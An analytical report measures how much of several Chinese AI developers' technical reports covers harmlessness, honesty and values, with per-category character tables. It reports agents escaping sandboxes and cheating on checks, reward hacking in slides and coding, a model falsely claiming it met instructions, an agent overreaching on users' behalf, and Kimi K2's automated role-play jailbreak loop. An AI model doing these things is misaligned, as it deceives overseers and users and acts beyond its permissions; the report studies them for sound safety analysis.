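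In September 2026, DeepSeek published a separate paper about the platform, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a co-author. Each production unit can run about three million sandboxes a day and more than 380,000 at once, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek披露智能体训练平台 提升效率并降低失控风险*. With so many agents at work, even rare misbehavior would happen often.

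The team reports that in its experience agents are "not trustworthy" while carrying out tasks. They can damage file systems, use up resources, or disrupt parts of the system that other tasks depend on. Some also looked for answers through channels the team hadn't intended. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek 新论文公开 Agent 训练，梁文锋署名*, these channels led outside the sandbox in several cases, and checking only the final answer would not have exposed the cheating.

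DeepSeek responded with tighter access controls and closer monitoring, but the team concludes that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehavior and system failures. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed. Lianhe Zaobao also mentions, as industry background, incidents in which agents broke out of their sandboxes and entered other systems, but it does not attribute them to DeepSeek's agents.

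If the V4 report had included a similar paragraph, it would have counted as agentic text under the coding rule for reward hacking and been flagged as relevant to safety, but harmlessness would have stayed at zero.

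## Qwen and MiniMax reports

Alibaba and MiniMax release new models more often than they publish full reports about them. The latest full report on Qwen's general-purpose models appears to be *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025), though Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. MiniMax's latest is *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (May 2026), which covers its models from M2 to M2.7 and replaces Chen, Li and colleagues' *MiniMax-M1* (June 2025).

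Alibaba has also published papers on narrower subjects. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) is about a model for coding agents, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is about a multimodal model, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) is about architecture. None of them is a fair substitute for a report on the main model, since a paper on a coding model, for example, has little reason to discuss how a chatbot answers a question about poisons.

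| Category | Qwen3 characters | Qwen3 text share | Qwen3 depth level | M2 characters | M2 text share | M2 depth level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness text | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Honesty text | 200 | 2% | 3 | 700 | 1% | 2 |
| Values text | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Format text | 2,000 | 15% | 3 | 700 | 1% | 3 |
| Reasoning text | 5,800 | 45% | 3 | 2,900 | 6% | 3 |
| Agentic text | 300 | 2% | 3 | 39,600 | 79% | 3 |
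| Other text | 4,700 | 36% | – | 6,100 | 12% | – |
| Benchmark share | – | 4% | – | – | 0% | – |

These are one reader's estimates. The Qwen3 figures are rougher than the M2 figures, and the larger Qwen3 shares could be off by five points or more. Qwen3's post-training section also has only about 13,000 characters, compared with 50,000 for M2, so a single 600-character paragraph would change one of its shares by nearly five points. The gap between 2% and 1% for honesty is therefore too small to interpret.

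In May 2025 Alibaba's team wrote mostly about teaching a model to reason, and a year later MiniMax's team wrote mostly about teaching one to use tools. The difference between the amounts of reasoning and agentic text is large enough that no reasonable recount would eliminate it. Neither team's post-training section has a passage on harmlessness or values.

### Qwen3's stages

Alibaba trained the largest Qwen3 models in four stages. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists the stages as a "cold start" on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning for reasoning, "thinking mode fusion", and general reinforcement learning. Alibaba distilled the smaller models from the larger ones.

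Alibaba's team describes the reasoning stages precisely. It used 3,995 problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning, and reports that the flagship's score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. The team gives no comparable figures for refusals, such as how many harmful requests it used or how much the refusal rate changed.

Thinking mode fusion lets one model either answer immediately or reason first. Users switch modes by adding a tag to their message. The team describes the tags and the layout of the training examples at some length, and this description makes up most of the 15% of Qwen3's report coded as format text. A coder who counted the tags as part of reasoning would move about ten percentage points from the format row to the reasoning row.

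General reinforcement learning is where text about harmlessness would most naturally appear. The team scored the model on more than 20 tasks, each with its own criteria, and sorts their aims into five groups:

- following instructions
- following format conventions
- matching people's preferences in open-ended conversation
- using tools
- specialized situations

The team mentions helpfulness, engagement and style when discussing people's preferences. Some of the 20 tasks could have involved dangerous requests, but the team doesn't describe any that did.

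The only text on honesty is one sentence in the last group. When the model answers from retrieved documents, the team rewards accurate answers that fit the context, to reduce hallucination (inventing facts).

Alibaba also tested honesty directly, which is why honesty gets a depth level of 3. Its internal test, CounterFactQA, consists of questions with false premises. An invented example is "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" A good answer points out that he won only one. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, scored 50.4 after the reasoning stages, 61.3 after thinking mode fusion and 68.1 after general reinforcement learning.

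Of the roughly 27 tests in the Qwen3 report's results tables, only CounterFactQA covers safety or honesty, which gives Qwen3 a benchmark share of 4%. None of the 23 tests in the main comparison with other companies' models covers either topic, so the share in those tables alone is zero. The report gives no comparable result for refusals or jailbreaks.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* acknowledges that thinking-mode scores on AIME'24 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell after the two stages that improved the CounterFactQA score. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's most specialized skills, and it accepted the loss to make Qwen3 more versatile. A developer could report the trade-offs of safety training in the same way, giving refusal rates and mathematics scores before and after.

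Safety comes up once, in the account of pre-training. The team labeled more than 30 trillion tokens of text by educational value, field, domain and safety, to help it filter and combine the data. The team doesn't say what made a text unsafe or how much it removed. Harmlessness therefore gets a depth level of 1.

These counts may not describe the Qwen3 model someone is using. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* covers versions from July 2025 that always reason first and have no switch between modes. Alibaba must have changed the post-training for those versions, since switching modes was a large part of what the original report describes.

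### MiniMax's filters against invented answers

About four-fifths of MiniMax's section is agentic text. MiniMax's team explains how it turned GitHub pull requests, Stack Overflow threads, spreadsheets and slide decks into training tasks, and describes Forge, the system that runs reinforcement learning for agents. Forge counts as agentic text here, as does DeepSeek's DSec. Counting Forge as other text would lower agentic text to about 60% and raise other text to about 32%.

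The text on honesty is only three sentences long, but it describes real training methods. MiniMax has stronger models attempt each task, discards the attempts that fail certain checks, and trains its own model on the rest. Each web research task comes with a specification of the evidence an answer needs, and MiniMax keeps an attempt only if its answer is based on evidence the model retrieved.

This check covers more than accuracy. If a task asks for a company's 2023 revenue and the teacher model gives the right figure from memory without opening a page, the team would discard the attempt under MiniMax's rule. Training on it would teach the new model to state figures it hadn't looked up, which might be wrong.

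For research questions with no single right answer, a judge model scores each attempt on factual accuracy, transparency, handling of uncertainty, and disclosure of risks. For office work, a cleanup step removes attempts that contain invented data, references or entities.

These passages describe honesty training more concretely than any other post-training section counted so far. DeepSeek's section on V4 has nothing comparable, and Qwen3's single sentence gives only the aim of a reward. But MiniMax doesn't report how many attempts it discarded or how often the finished model still invents things, so honesty gets a depth level of 2. The filters also apply only to agents doing research and office work. For ordinary questions, the team says it chose among candidate answers to meet "preference-aligned quality requirements", but doesn't list them.

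MiniMax describes the stronger models as "a rotating set of strong teacher models" and doesn't name them in the sections on web research, office work or slides. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers, so knowing which models were the teachers would help readers work out where M2's behavior came from.

### What MiniMax rewards

During reinforcement learning, MiniMax gives an agent a reward at each step $t$ that combines three quantities:

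$$r_t = \alpha \, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The process reward scores the agent's behavior during the task. It includes penalties for mixing languages and for badly formatted tool calls, and a bonus for well-structured reasoning. The speed reward compares the time the agent took with a reference time. The performance reward measures success at the task, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the other two rewards.

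A penalty for harmful actions would fit easily into the process reward. If one agent asks the user before deleting old files to clear disk space and another deletes them at once, both finish the task and get the same performance reward, but the second finishes sooner and gets a higher speed reward. Unless the task's own checks or some other penalty catch the deletion, training would favor the second agent. MiniMax doesn't mention a penalty for harmful actions, but it may well have one, because the team introduces its list of process rewards with the word "including".

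The post-training section mentions reward hacking once, in a passage about role-play. MiniMax uses feedback from people who use its products to train its models to play fictional characters. To limit reward hacking, it monitors entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. A sudden fall in variety can mean the model has found one pattern that scores well and is repeating it.

The same passage is the closest the section comes to discussing the model's character. It counts as other text because it concerns whether the model stays in a role that fits the user's preferences, not the principles the model itself should follow. The team uses "misalignment" here for failures such as breaking character or contradicting the story. Counting the passage's 1,400 characters as values text would raise the values share to 3%.

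MiniMax says its role-play test scores correlate strongly with online engagement. Training a model on what keeps people engaged could also teach it to flatter them, which raises an honesty concern. MiniMax doesn't mention checking for this in the passage.

Values gets a depth level of 1 because of a single phrase. One of the five parts of the rubric for office tasks is "regional appropriateness". The team doesn't define it, so it might mean using the right date format or respecting a country's political norms.

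Two other passages have some bearing on safety. In one, about 275 characters long, the team says it is expanding CVE-Factory, a system that creates training tasks about software vulnerabilities, towards autonomous cybersecurity research. It says the aims are to analyze vulnerabilities and defend against attacks. The coder counted the passage as agentic text and flagged it as safety-relevant, since a model that can find a weakness can often help someone exploit it.

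The other is in a separate chapter on what MiniMax calls self-evolution. M2.7 reads the logs of the company's training runs, diagnoses problems, fixes code and changes settings. It handles 30% to 50% of the reinforcement learning team's daily work on these experiments, while people plan the experiments and review major decisions. The team lists "safety guardrails" among the features of the model's workspace, and harmlessness gets its depth level of 1 from that mention. The team doesn't describe the guardrails, which leaves out what a reader would most want to know about an AI system that edits training code, such as which files it can't change.

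MiniMax's main results table has 23 tests, all on coding, search, office work, reasoning or knowledge. Outside testers have examined M2's safety, but the company's report includes no safety tests.

### What earlier reports named

Both developers used to write more about harmlessness. The post-training section of Alibaba's July 2024 report on Qwen2 opens with the aim of making the model helpful, honest and harmless. It then describes written principles on matters such as safety and values. Alibaba's team had models write responses that followed the principles and responses that broke them, and used both as training data. This description would count as both harmlessness and values text.

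The Qwen2 team also published a safety test. It collected prompts likely to get past a model's refusals, in several languages, and measured how often each model gave a harmful response:

- On illegal behavior, Qwen2-72B-Instruct gave no harmful responses, the same as GPT-4.
- On fraud, it gave them 2.4% of the time, against 3.4% for GPT-4.
- On privacy, the figures were 2.5% and 3.4%.
- On pornography, they were 22.9% and 23.6%.

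This is a depth level of 3 for harmlessness. The team published the figure for pornography even though it is unflattering, which gave later teams something to improve on.

Alibaba's next report, on Qwen2.5, lists truthfulness, harmlessness and debiasing among its six criteria for labeling preference data. Qwen3's team also trained a reward model on human preference data, but their report doesn't list the criteria. The labelers may have used the same six or looked only for the helpfulness and engagement that the report mentions, and these two approaches would produce rather different models.

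The older safety test covered several languages, and multilingual safety testing became more important with Qwen3. Alibaba increased the number of languages in its pre-training data from 29 to 119, according to a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. A model that refuses a request in English or Chinese doesn't always refuse it in a language with less training data. The Qwen3 team reports multilingual results for mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, but none for refusals.

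MiniMax took a similar approach. Its January 2025 report on MiniMax-01 describes scoring answers on correctness, truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. To judge truthfulness, MiniMax broke answers into separate statements and checked them. For harmlessness, it collected prompts for specific categories of danger and trained a reward model on written safety rules, balanced with rules on helpfulness so that MiniMax-01 wouldn't refuse reasonable requests.

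The M2 report has no equivalent to any of this except the checks on truthfulness, which remain as filters against invented evidence. Alibaba's reports changed in the same way, with harmlessness going from a depth level of 3 for Qwen2 to 1 for Qwen3, while honesty kept both a training method and a test result. The honesty that these reports still cover is mostly the kind that helps a model do its job well. The most likely reason is that invented facts make a product worse for almost every customer. A research agent that cites pages it never opened is useless to a bank, but few of the bank's staff will ever find out how it responds to a request for a nerve agent.

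### Releases without a report

Alibaba's newer flagships have no full report. The official source for Qwen3.5 is a blog post, *Qwen3.5: Towards Native Multimodal Agents*, according to the reference list in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 and gave its size (2.4 trillion parameters), the length of text it can handle and its positions in public rankings. The company had not published a technical report or model card for it when DeepLearning.AI covered the release in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, which lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

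These models should have no text share, rather than a share of 0%. A score of 0% for harmlessness means that a team described its post-training but left harmlessness out. If a team didn't describe its post-training, the text on reasoning and agentic training is missing too.

The difference has already mattered for M2. MiniMax released the model's weights in October 2025 without a technical report, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. The report appeared seven months later, with its three sentences on invented answers. Anyone who had recorded 0% for honesty before then, rather than "no document", would have had to correct it.

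Recording missing reports as zeros would also distort comparisons over time. A developer that published one detailed report and then three blog posts would appear to have lost interest in safety, even if it had only stopped writing reports. Leaving out releases without reports would hide how much less the developer now publishes. The clearest solution is to list them separately.

It can be hard to tell whether a report exists. When MiniMax launched M3 in June 2026, it promised to release the weights and a technical report within ten days, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M3 open-weight model with a million token context challenges proprietary leaders*. MiniMax's model card links to a "technical report", but the link is in the section on MiniMax Sparse Attention, a method for processing long texts with less computation, and seems to lead to a paper on that method rather than M3 as a whole.

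Several of MiniMax's blog posts contain information about training. MiniMax (2026) wrote about M2.1's post-training in a January 2026 blog post, four months before the full report. In its launch post for M2.5, MiniMax says the model developed a habit during training of planning a program's features and structure before writing any code. MiniMax also advertises in that post that the model can run for an hour for a dollar.

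A post on MaxProof, a method for mathematical proofs, is more relevant to reward hacking. MaxProof trains M3 with a verifier, a model that judges whether a proof is sound. MiniMax lists "verifier alignment" among the steps, which presumably means making the verifier's judgments match those of a competent mathematician. If the verifier accepts some bad proofs, M3 can learn to write proofs like them. The same weakness makes reward hacking possible in coding, though MiniMax presents the work as a way to get better at mathematics.

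Text shares from posts like these wouldn't be comparable with those in the table, because a company can choose which part of training a post covers. A post about proofs, for example, would have a very high share of reasoning text whatever the balance of the company's training as a whole.

### Safety work in separate papers

Alibaba's Qwen team has done more on safety than its main report suggests. In October 2025, five months after the Qwen3 report, the team published a paper on Qwen3Guard, a family of models that classify prompts and responses as safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label is for material that some operators would allow and others would block, so each operator can choose how strict to be. One version classifies complete responses, and another checks each token as the main model writes it, so an operator can stop a harmful answer partway through.

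Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, the same number as Qwen3. Its categories of unsafe content include violence, self-harm, personal information and politically sensitive topics. The last category involves political norms, which count as values text, and the Qwen3 report has no values text.

Qwen3Guard is a separate download, so it doesn't make Qwen3 itself any more cautious. But the team also tried using the classifier to reward Qwen3-4B, a small model, during training. Rewarding safety alone would push a model towards refusing everything, since a refusal is nearly always safe, so the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalized needless refusals.

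If this experiment had been in the Qwen3 report's post-training section, harmlessness would have reached depth level 3, with a text share well above zero. The experiment shows that the team knew how to train for refusals and was interested in doing it well, but not that it trained the released Qwen3 models this way. The experiment came later and used one small model.

In June 2026 the Qwen team published *The Verification Horizon: No Silver Bullet for Coding Agent Rewards*, which concludes that no single way of rewarding coding agents solves the problem. According to a summary posted with the paper on Hugging Face, an agent finds new gaps in its tests as it gets stronger, and improving only the agent "just gets you to the next exploit faster", so developers also have to keep rebuilding the tests, judges and monitors that check its work.

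This view is more pessimistic than that of the Qwen3 report, which mentions reward hacking briefly and says that well-designed rules can prevent it. The view probably changed because the work did. A rule can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, which leaves the model little to exploit. A coding agent works in a whole software project, where it may be able to edit the tests, special-case the inputs they use, or find the answer in the project's history. Under the coding rule, most of the paper would count as agentic text and carry a safety flag, so the harmlessness share would have stayed at zero even if the main report had included the paper.

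In September 2026, Alibaba also tested the safety of its own Qwen3.8 and of rival models. These tests don't count toward Qwen3.8-Max's text share or benchmark share, because both measures need a technical report. Alibaba chose the questions and decided what counted as a failure, so the results would be more convincing if someone outside the company ran the same tests and got similar figures.

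## Kimi and GLM reports

In July 2025, Moonshot AI described how it attacked its own model to find unsafe answers and how it trained the model not to make unsupported claims. Its post-training text for K2.5, published in early 2026, covers neither subject. Z.ai's text for GLM-5, from February 2026, has one sentence about misleading users and nothing about harmful requests.

| Category | K2.5 characters | K2.5 text share | K2.5 depth level | GLM-5 characters | GLM-5 text share | GLM-5 depth level |
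|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness text | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Honesty text | 0 | 0% | 0 | 200 | under 1% | 2 |
| Values text | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Format text | 0 | 0% | 3 | 1,000 | 2% | 3 |
| Reasoning text | 3,600 | 19% | 3 | 1,900 | 5% | 3 |
| Agentic text | 8,000 | 42% | 3 | 24,500 | 60% | 3 |
| Other text | 7,400 | 39% | – | 13,400 | 33% | – |
| Benchmark share | – | 0% | – | – | 0% | – |

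The Kimi columns cover K2.5, not K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The counts are one reader's estimates. The larger shares could be off by several percentage points, partly because both reports contain many equations, which different programs convert to different numbers of characters. The depth levels are based only on the chapters on training and the main results, so a level of zero could be higher if an appendix mentions safety.

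Both developers describe their post-training in more than one chapter. The GLM-5 count includes the chapter on "agentic engineering" as well as the one called "Post-Training". Counting only the "Post-Training" chapter would lower the share of agentic text from 60% to about 14% and raise the share of honesty text to 1%.

### Safety and honesty in the K2 report

In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's team starts its safety work with prompts that people wrote to cover risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Three models then turn these into harder prompts. An attack model rewrites a prompt to try to get an unsafe answer, for instance by presenting the request as role-play, fiction or academic discussion. A target model responds, and a judge model uses a rubric to decide whether the attack got past the target's safeguards. The attack model then keeps trying new versions.

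In an invented example, a blunt request for help with a refund scam might become a request for a crime novel scene in which an uncle explains the scam to his nephew. A model trained only on the blunt version could learn to refuse requests that contain certain words. The loop searches for versions that the current model fails to refuse, which a fixed list of refusals can't do.

The description ends with the judge's label of success or failure. The passage is in a chapter on tasks with checkable rewards, so the label probably becomes a reward in reinforcement learning. If so, a model could get full marks by refusing everything, and the team doesn't mention anything to prevent this in the passage. It also doesn't say how many prompts it wrote or generated, though it does say that it collected more than 3,000 real tools and created over 20,000 synthetic ones to teach the model tool use.

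One of the two parts of Moonshot's honesty training is a judge model that checks answers sentence by sentence and flags factual claims that nothing in the context supports. Moonshot uses its verdicts as a reward. For example, if an agent opens a hotel's page that doesn't mention food and then writes, "Breakfast is included," the judge should flag that sentence.

This judge checks a claim against the context, not against the world. If the hotel's page has the wrong price, an agent passes by repeating it and fails if it gives the right price from its training. This standard makes sense for a research agent, because its users need to be able to trace each claim. It is less useful for a chatbot answering from memory, which has no documents to check the answer against.

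The other part is a check on whether the model followed its instructions. Moonshot's team noticed that a model might claim to have met a requirement when it hadn't, for example by calling a 140-word summary "under 100 words". The team added a "hack-check layer" to catch what it calls deceptive claims. This counts as honesty text under the rule for reward hacking, because the model makes the false claim to the user.

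| K2 passage | Characters (approximate) | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, target and judge models | 800 | Harmlessness text |
| Sentence-level judge | 500 | Honesty text |
| Check for false claims of compliance | 200 | Honesty text |
| Keeping answers in line with the model's "core identity" | 200 | Values text |

The part of K2's post-training section that covers data and rewards is about 15,000 characters long. About 5% of it is about harmlessness, 5% about honesty and 1% about values. These shares would be somewhat lower if the count included the training algorithm and infrastructure. They are higher than in any later report counted so far, but they amount to only a few paragraphs.

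This passage alone would give harmlessness a depth level of 2, but results in the report's separate safety evaluation section could raise it.

### K2 as its own judge

K2 grades its own work on tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. It writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against three sets of rubrics. Moonshot says the "core" rubrics represent the fundamental values of its assistant. The "prescriptive" rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's annotators wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction.

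The core and prescriptive rubrics are in appendices, so anything in them about flattery or honesty is not counted in the text share. In the main text, the coder could count only the description of how K2 uses the rubrics, and most of that description is about other topics.

Moonshot's team says some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility" to weigh rubrics against its own prior judgment. It isn't clear whether this flexibility extends to the mandatory ones. That would matter much more for a rubric on dangerous requests than for one on prose style, because a critic that can override the rule might rank a vivid, harmful answer above a dull refusal.

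The team also keeps training the critic on tasks with known answers, and argues that this makes its judgments of subjective work more reliable. A critic that learns to spot flawed proofs may well get better at spotting weak arguments in essays. It's less obvious that the critic would get better at recognizing dangerous chemistry questions, since the danger depends on what someone could do with the answer, not on whether the answer is correct.

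Moonshot says it designed the framework to align the model with preferences that include helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety. It reports improvements in understanding users' intent, creative writing, complex reasoning and language comprehension, but doesn't mention any in factuality or safety.

### What remains in K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends the self-grading system from conversation to coding, search and other agents. The attack model, the sentence-level judge and the check for deceptive claims don't appear in its post-training text.

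The graders' criteria have also changed. The team says K2.5's graders follow "Kimi's values", such as helpfulness, readiness of the response, relevance, the right level of detail, the look of the finished work, and strict instruction following. The list no longer includes factuality or safety, though "such as" suggests it may be incomplete.

The values in this sentence are qualities of a good product, not principles for the model to live by, though a keyword search for "values" would find it. Most of them concern helpfulness or format. The coder couldn't split a single sentence among those qualities, so it counts as other text, and the values topic gets a depth level of 1 for the bare mention. Counting this sentence and a similar one about "internal value criteria" as values text would give the topic a share of about 2%.

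K2.5 may still have learned caution from K2. Moonshot built K2.5 from a version of K2 saved near the end of pre-training, so it wouldn't have started with the refusals K2 learned afterwards. But K2 and a later reasoning version, K2 Thinking, generated some of the example answers for K2.5's supervised fine-tuning. If the prompts included dangerous requests, K2's refusals would have become training data for K2.5.

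The team also says it followed the fine-tuning pipeline it had established for K2, so it may have repeated the safety training without describing it again. Successor reports often save space this way, and we can't tell from a count of the newer report alone whether the work was repeated or abandoned. However, Moonshot's team does explain how it rewards open-ended answers, which it had already covered for K2.

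### Training a swarm

Most of what the K2.5 report says about agents concerns Agent Swarm, in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents (copies of itself or smaller models) that work in parallel. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, because if the subagents were trained too, it would be hard to tell whether a bad result came from the orchestrator's plan or the subagents' work.

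The reward for the orchestrator is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, since it would otherwise tend to do everything itself. On its own, this bonus would encourage what the team calls "spurious parallelism", where the orchestrator creates many subagents with no useful work to do. The middle term counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term measures how well the whole task went. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the last term counts.

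The team measures time by the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage takes 1 + 10 = 11 steps, compared with 21 if the subagents worked one after another. Adding subagents saves time only if it shortens the longest job.

Spurious parallelism is a form of reward hacking, so the coder counted the passage as agentic text and flagged it. The flagged text also includes one sentence on using several rubrics to prevent reward hacking, and totals about 560 characters, or 3% of the section.

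Dividing work among agents also creates a safety problem that the team doesn't discuss in this text. Suppose a user asks for a former partner's daily movements. One subagent might look up a gym's class times, another a car's registration, and a third some public photographs. Each task could look harmless to a subagent that never sees the original request. So the orchestrator would have to refuse, and it is the only part that this training changes.

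### Shorter reasoning and better "calibration"

Much of the text on reasoning describes Toggle, a method for shortening the model's thinking. Training alternates between two phases. In one, a correct answer must stay within a token budget to earn its reward, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. In the other, the model can use as many tokens as the system allows. The team sets each problem's budget from the lengths of earlier correct answers.

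Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, where it shortened output by 25% to 30% with little effect on benchmark scores. Among other changes, the model repeated checks less often. Less checking might lead to more unconfirmed claims, which benchmark averages wouldn't necessarily show.

Moonshot found that reinforcement learning on images also improved results on text, raising the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 84.3% to 86.4%. The team suggests that the training "enhances calibration" and reduces uncertainty on some kinds of question. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, which would concern honesty. But the team reports no measure of confidence and uses the idea to explain better scores, so the coder counted the sentence as reasoning text. Counting its 200 characters as honesty text instead would give honesty a share of 1%.

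None of the 46 tests in K2.5's main results table measures harmlessness or honesty. The closest is SimpleQA Verified, on which K2.5 answered 36.9% of factual questions correctly. As with DeepSeek's V4, the score doesn't show how many of the other 63% were invented answers and how many were admissions of ignorance.

### K3

Moonshot AI's technical report on K3 is 47 pages long, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. In the abstract, Moonshot describes post-training as reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot doesn't mention harmlessness or honesty there, but an abstract is too short to show what the full report leaves out.

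Moonshot AI's training pipeline now resembles DeepSeek's. According to a third party's notes on the release, Moonshot did supervised fine-tuning, then trained nine specialists by domain and level of effort, and finally distilled them into a single model. Three domains at three effort levels would account for the nine, so there was probably no separate safety specialist. Any refusal training would most likely belong to the general domain.

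The launch post is more open about K3's behavior than about its safety training. Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. Because the training emphasized long and difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it runs into a small problem or an unclear instruction. If developers need an agent to stay within set limits, Moonshot advises them to write those limits into the agent's instructions.

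This is useful safety information, and Moonshot also names a likely cause, which is that rewarding an agent for finishing hard tasks favors guessing what the user wants over stopping to ask. If the same paragraph had appeared in a post-training section, it would have counted as agentic text with a safety flag. The remedy leaves most of the work to customers, though, and the model falls back on its own judgment about anything they forget to forbid.

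The launch post has results for 30 tests, none of them on harmlessness or honesty. One vision test, WorldVQA, appears in a "ForceAnswer" version, a name that suggests the model must answer even when it doesn't know. The post mentions refusals only in a footnote about a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When that model refused a request in one of the coding tests, another Claude model took over.

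### GLM-5's general stage, aim by aim

The general round of reinforcement learning in *GLM-5* is where Z.ai's team would most naturally discuss honesty and refusals. The team gives it three aims: "foundational correctness", "emotional intelligence" and "task-specific quality". The first covers five kinds of error. Taken one at a time, they would fall into these categories:

| Aim | Category it belongs to | Reason |
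|---|---|---|
| Fewer failures to follow instructions | Format text | The category includes following explicit instructions |
| Fewer logical inconsistencies | Reasoning text | The purpose is sound logic |
| Fewer factual inaccuracies | Honesty text | The purpose is truthfulness |
| Fewer hallucinations | Honesty text | The purpose is to avoid invented facts |
| Less awkward language | Format text | The purpose is style |
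| Emotional intelligence | Format text | The team wants answers that are closer to natural human communication |
| Task-specific quality | Other text | It covers general helpfulness in writing, translation, role-play and similar tasks |

The character counts don't match the table exactly because the coding rule doesn't divide sentences. Z.ai lists all five kinds of error in one sentence, which is mainly about what makes an answer usable, so the whole sentence counts as other text, including the words about hallucinations.

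The honesty text comes two sentences later, where the team explains that an answer with factual errors, or one that misreads the user's intent, can "actively mislead the user, no matter how polished it may appear". Its 200 characters count because they give a reason for accuracy that concerns the user's beliefs. If the coder had also counted the list of errors, honesty's share would be 1%.

The passage on emotional intelligence was harder to classify. The team wants GLM-5 to be empathetic and insightful, which sounds like a description of character and could count as values text. But the team presents this as a way to improve the user's experience, and most of the passage is about natural and engaging communication. Even if all 270 characters counted as values text, the share for values would still be under 1%.

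As with MiniMax's role-play training, rewarding engaging answers could teach the model to flatter people. Z.ai's team calls correctness a prerequisite for the other aims, which should help, but it doesn't say how the rewards enforce this. For example, it doesn't say whether a charming answer with an invented fact gets no reward or a smaller one.

None of the aims covers harmful requests. A clear, accurate and friendly guide to breaking into a neighbor's house could meet all of them. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5 to refuse at another stage, but the report's description of supervised fine-tuning doesn't mention refusals either. Even for role-play, which users often use to try to get around refusals, the team selected examples for instruction following, expressive language, creativity, logic and consistency.

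### How GLM-5's rewards and final stage could preserve honesty

Z.ai uses three kinds of reward in the general stage, because each is weak in a different way:

- Rules are precise, but they can only check what someone can write as a rule, such as a word limit.
- Outcome reward models give steady scores, but the model in training can exploit superficial patterns that they happen to like.
- Generative reward models, which are language models that assess the answer, are harder to fool, but their scores vary more.

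Simple rules aren't enough to check whether a paragraph about a minor historical figure is true. A reward model might learn that accurate answers tend to include dates and names, and then give high scores to answers with invented ones. Z.ai's team combines the three kinds of judgment to balance these weaknesses, but doesn't report the weight it gives each or how often the combination catches a false claim.

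What the model learned in the general stage then has to survive the final one, in which earlier versions of GLM-5 act as teachers. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, the training signal is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose the student is asked a question with no known answer and writes a word that begins an admission of uncertainty. If the teacher's probability for that word was 0.6 and the student's was 0.2, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher's probability was 0.1 and the student's was 0.4, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely.

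So the student can recover a habit of admitting ignorance only if its teacher has that habit and the prompts bring it out. Z.ai draws the prompts from the teachers' own training sets and mixes them "in appropriate proportions". A mixture with few prompts from the general stage would do little to restore honesty, but Z.ai doesn't give the proportions.

### Agentic text with a bearing on safety

Z.ai reports a case of reward hacking in training GLM-5 to make slides. The rewards were based partly on measurements of the layout, such as whether the content fit on the page. Some versions of the model scored well on these measurements by cutting off text that was too long or by manipulating the spacing. The team fixed the software that draws the slides so that these tricks no longer worked.

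The case is minor, though a user would have lost part of a slide. After the training, the share of slides with the right shape rose from 40% to 92%. The coder counted the case as agentic text and flagged it. With the remarks on exploiting reward models, GLM-5 has about 900 flagged characters, or 2% of the section.

In another sentence of the same passage, Z.ai says it detects "hallucinated" images in slides. The coder counted this sentence as agentic text because Z.ai treats such images as a design fault, like duplicates. If a reader considered them invented evidence and counted the sentence under honesty instead, honesty's share would still be under 1%.

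The search training may do more for honesty than the team claims. Z.ai had a model without tools try each question eight times and removed any question it got right even once. If the model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, the question survives with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 6% at $p = 0.3$. The remaining questions mostly reward agents that look things up instead of relying on memory. But the team's stated purpose is to make the questions difficult, so this passage counts as text about agentic ability rather than honesty.

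### A security test listed under coding

None of the 18 tests in GLM-5's main results table measures harmlessness or honesty. In a separate set of tests based on everyday use, Z.ai includes SimpleQA and notes that it divides answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which an honesty test needs to do. But the benchmark share covers only results tables, so it excludes the world-knowledge results, which Z.ai presents in a chart comparing GLM-5 with GLM-4.7.

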